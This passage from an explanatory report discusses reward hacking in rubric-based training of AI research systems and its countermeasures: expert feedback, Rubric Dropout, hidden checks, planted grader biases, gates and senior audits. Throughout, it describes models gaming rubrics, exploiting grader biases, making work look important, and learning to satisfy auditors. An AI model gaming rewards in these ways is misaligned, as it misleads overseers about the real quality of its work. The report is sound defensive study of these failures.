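The rubric did no better than the original instructions, even with fresh feedback. Retraining recovered the full gain with about a tenth of the expert judgments that direct training needed. Gong and colleagues' models, trained on journals' decisions, also learned well from examples. In Ye and Benton's other task, writing short stories, a proxy that learned only from the expert's scores failed much sooner than one that also learned from the expert's written reasons. So senior raters who want to train a reward model should explain their verdicts.

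Even a tenth of the expert work is a lot. For experiment plans, the successful version that used the least expert work began with 3,000 expert judgments and added 1,500 at each update. At half an hour per plan, a person would need 1,500 hours for the first batch alone. Human experts would also disagree with each other more than one AI model disagrees with itself. Nobody carried out the plans, so a higher score means that Opus 4.5 judged the plans to be better, not that the experiments would have worked. If the expert can't recognise a certain kind of mistake, new feedback from that expert will not correct it.

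### Hidden items, gates and audits

Organisers could also hide some of the checks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested something similar by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a model can't earn a reward from the same easy item every time.

Yang and colleagues slowed the decline by dropping about half the items at each step, but they didn't stop it. On science questions, a stronger judge's score for the ordinary model fell 21.5 points from its peak of 67.5%, to about 46%. With items dropped, the score fell 16.4 points, to about 53%. On medical questions, the benefit was about two points. Stopping the ordinary science model at its peak would have helped much more, but finding the peak required the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much per word.

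Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If three items cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar items together.

These items were not truly hidden, since each affected the reward at some point. An organiser could instead keep some checks out of the reward permanently and use them only to test whether the rewarded score still reflects the quality of the research. Such checks can catch a system that satisfies the rewarded items without improving, but not faults that neither set covers.

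Other researchers look for weaknesses before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before the rubric is used as a reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in an AI grader and look for when a model starts to exploit them. Planting faults in papers tests junior raters in a similar way.

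Using checks only as gates removes the reward for doing more than is needed to pass. In the 40-hour example, suppose passing takes 15 hours of work on the checks. A researcher who would rather ignore the checks must still spend those 15 hours, but can spend the other 25 on the problem. The value is 15 × 25 = 375, close to the best possible 400. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly note that employers often use restrictions instead of bonuses when performance is hard to measure.

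A gate still has to test the right thing. If it only requires a section on limitations, a useless section will pass. Gates also leave the rest of the reward to the judgment components, so an AI system may learn to make its work look important. None of these experiments tested gates on research, so the case for using them here is mostly theoretical.

Senior audits address the problem most directly, but they have to cover whole papers as well as junior verdicts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the panel preferred the trained model whenever it judged by the rubric, so a senior who re-marked the same items would probably have missed the decline. The senior has to judge the whole papers before seeing their component scores. If papers with higher component scores stop looking better to the senior, the organiser should stop rewarding those scores until someone finds out why.

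Ye and Benton made this kind of comparison in the version that watched for over-optimization, collecting 100 expert judgments after every 50 training steps. If human experts spent half an hour on each plan, each comparison would take 50 hours. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a warning sign that takes less work to check, which is how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when shown the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. It could help an organiser decide when to ask seniors for an audit.

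Senior raters can have blind spots too. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. If organisers use every audit result as a new reward, the system may learn to satisfy the auditors as well. They should therefore keep some audits out of training, even though they must pay for senior judgments that the system never learns from.
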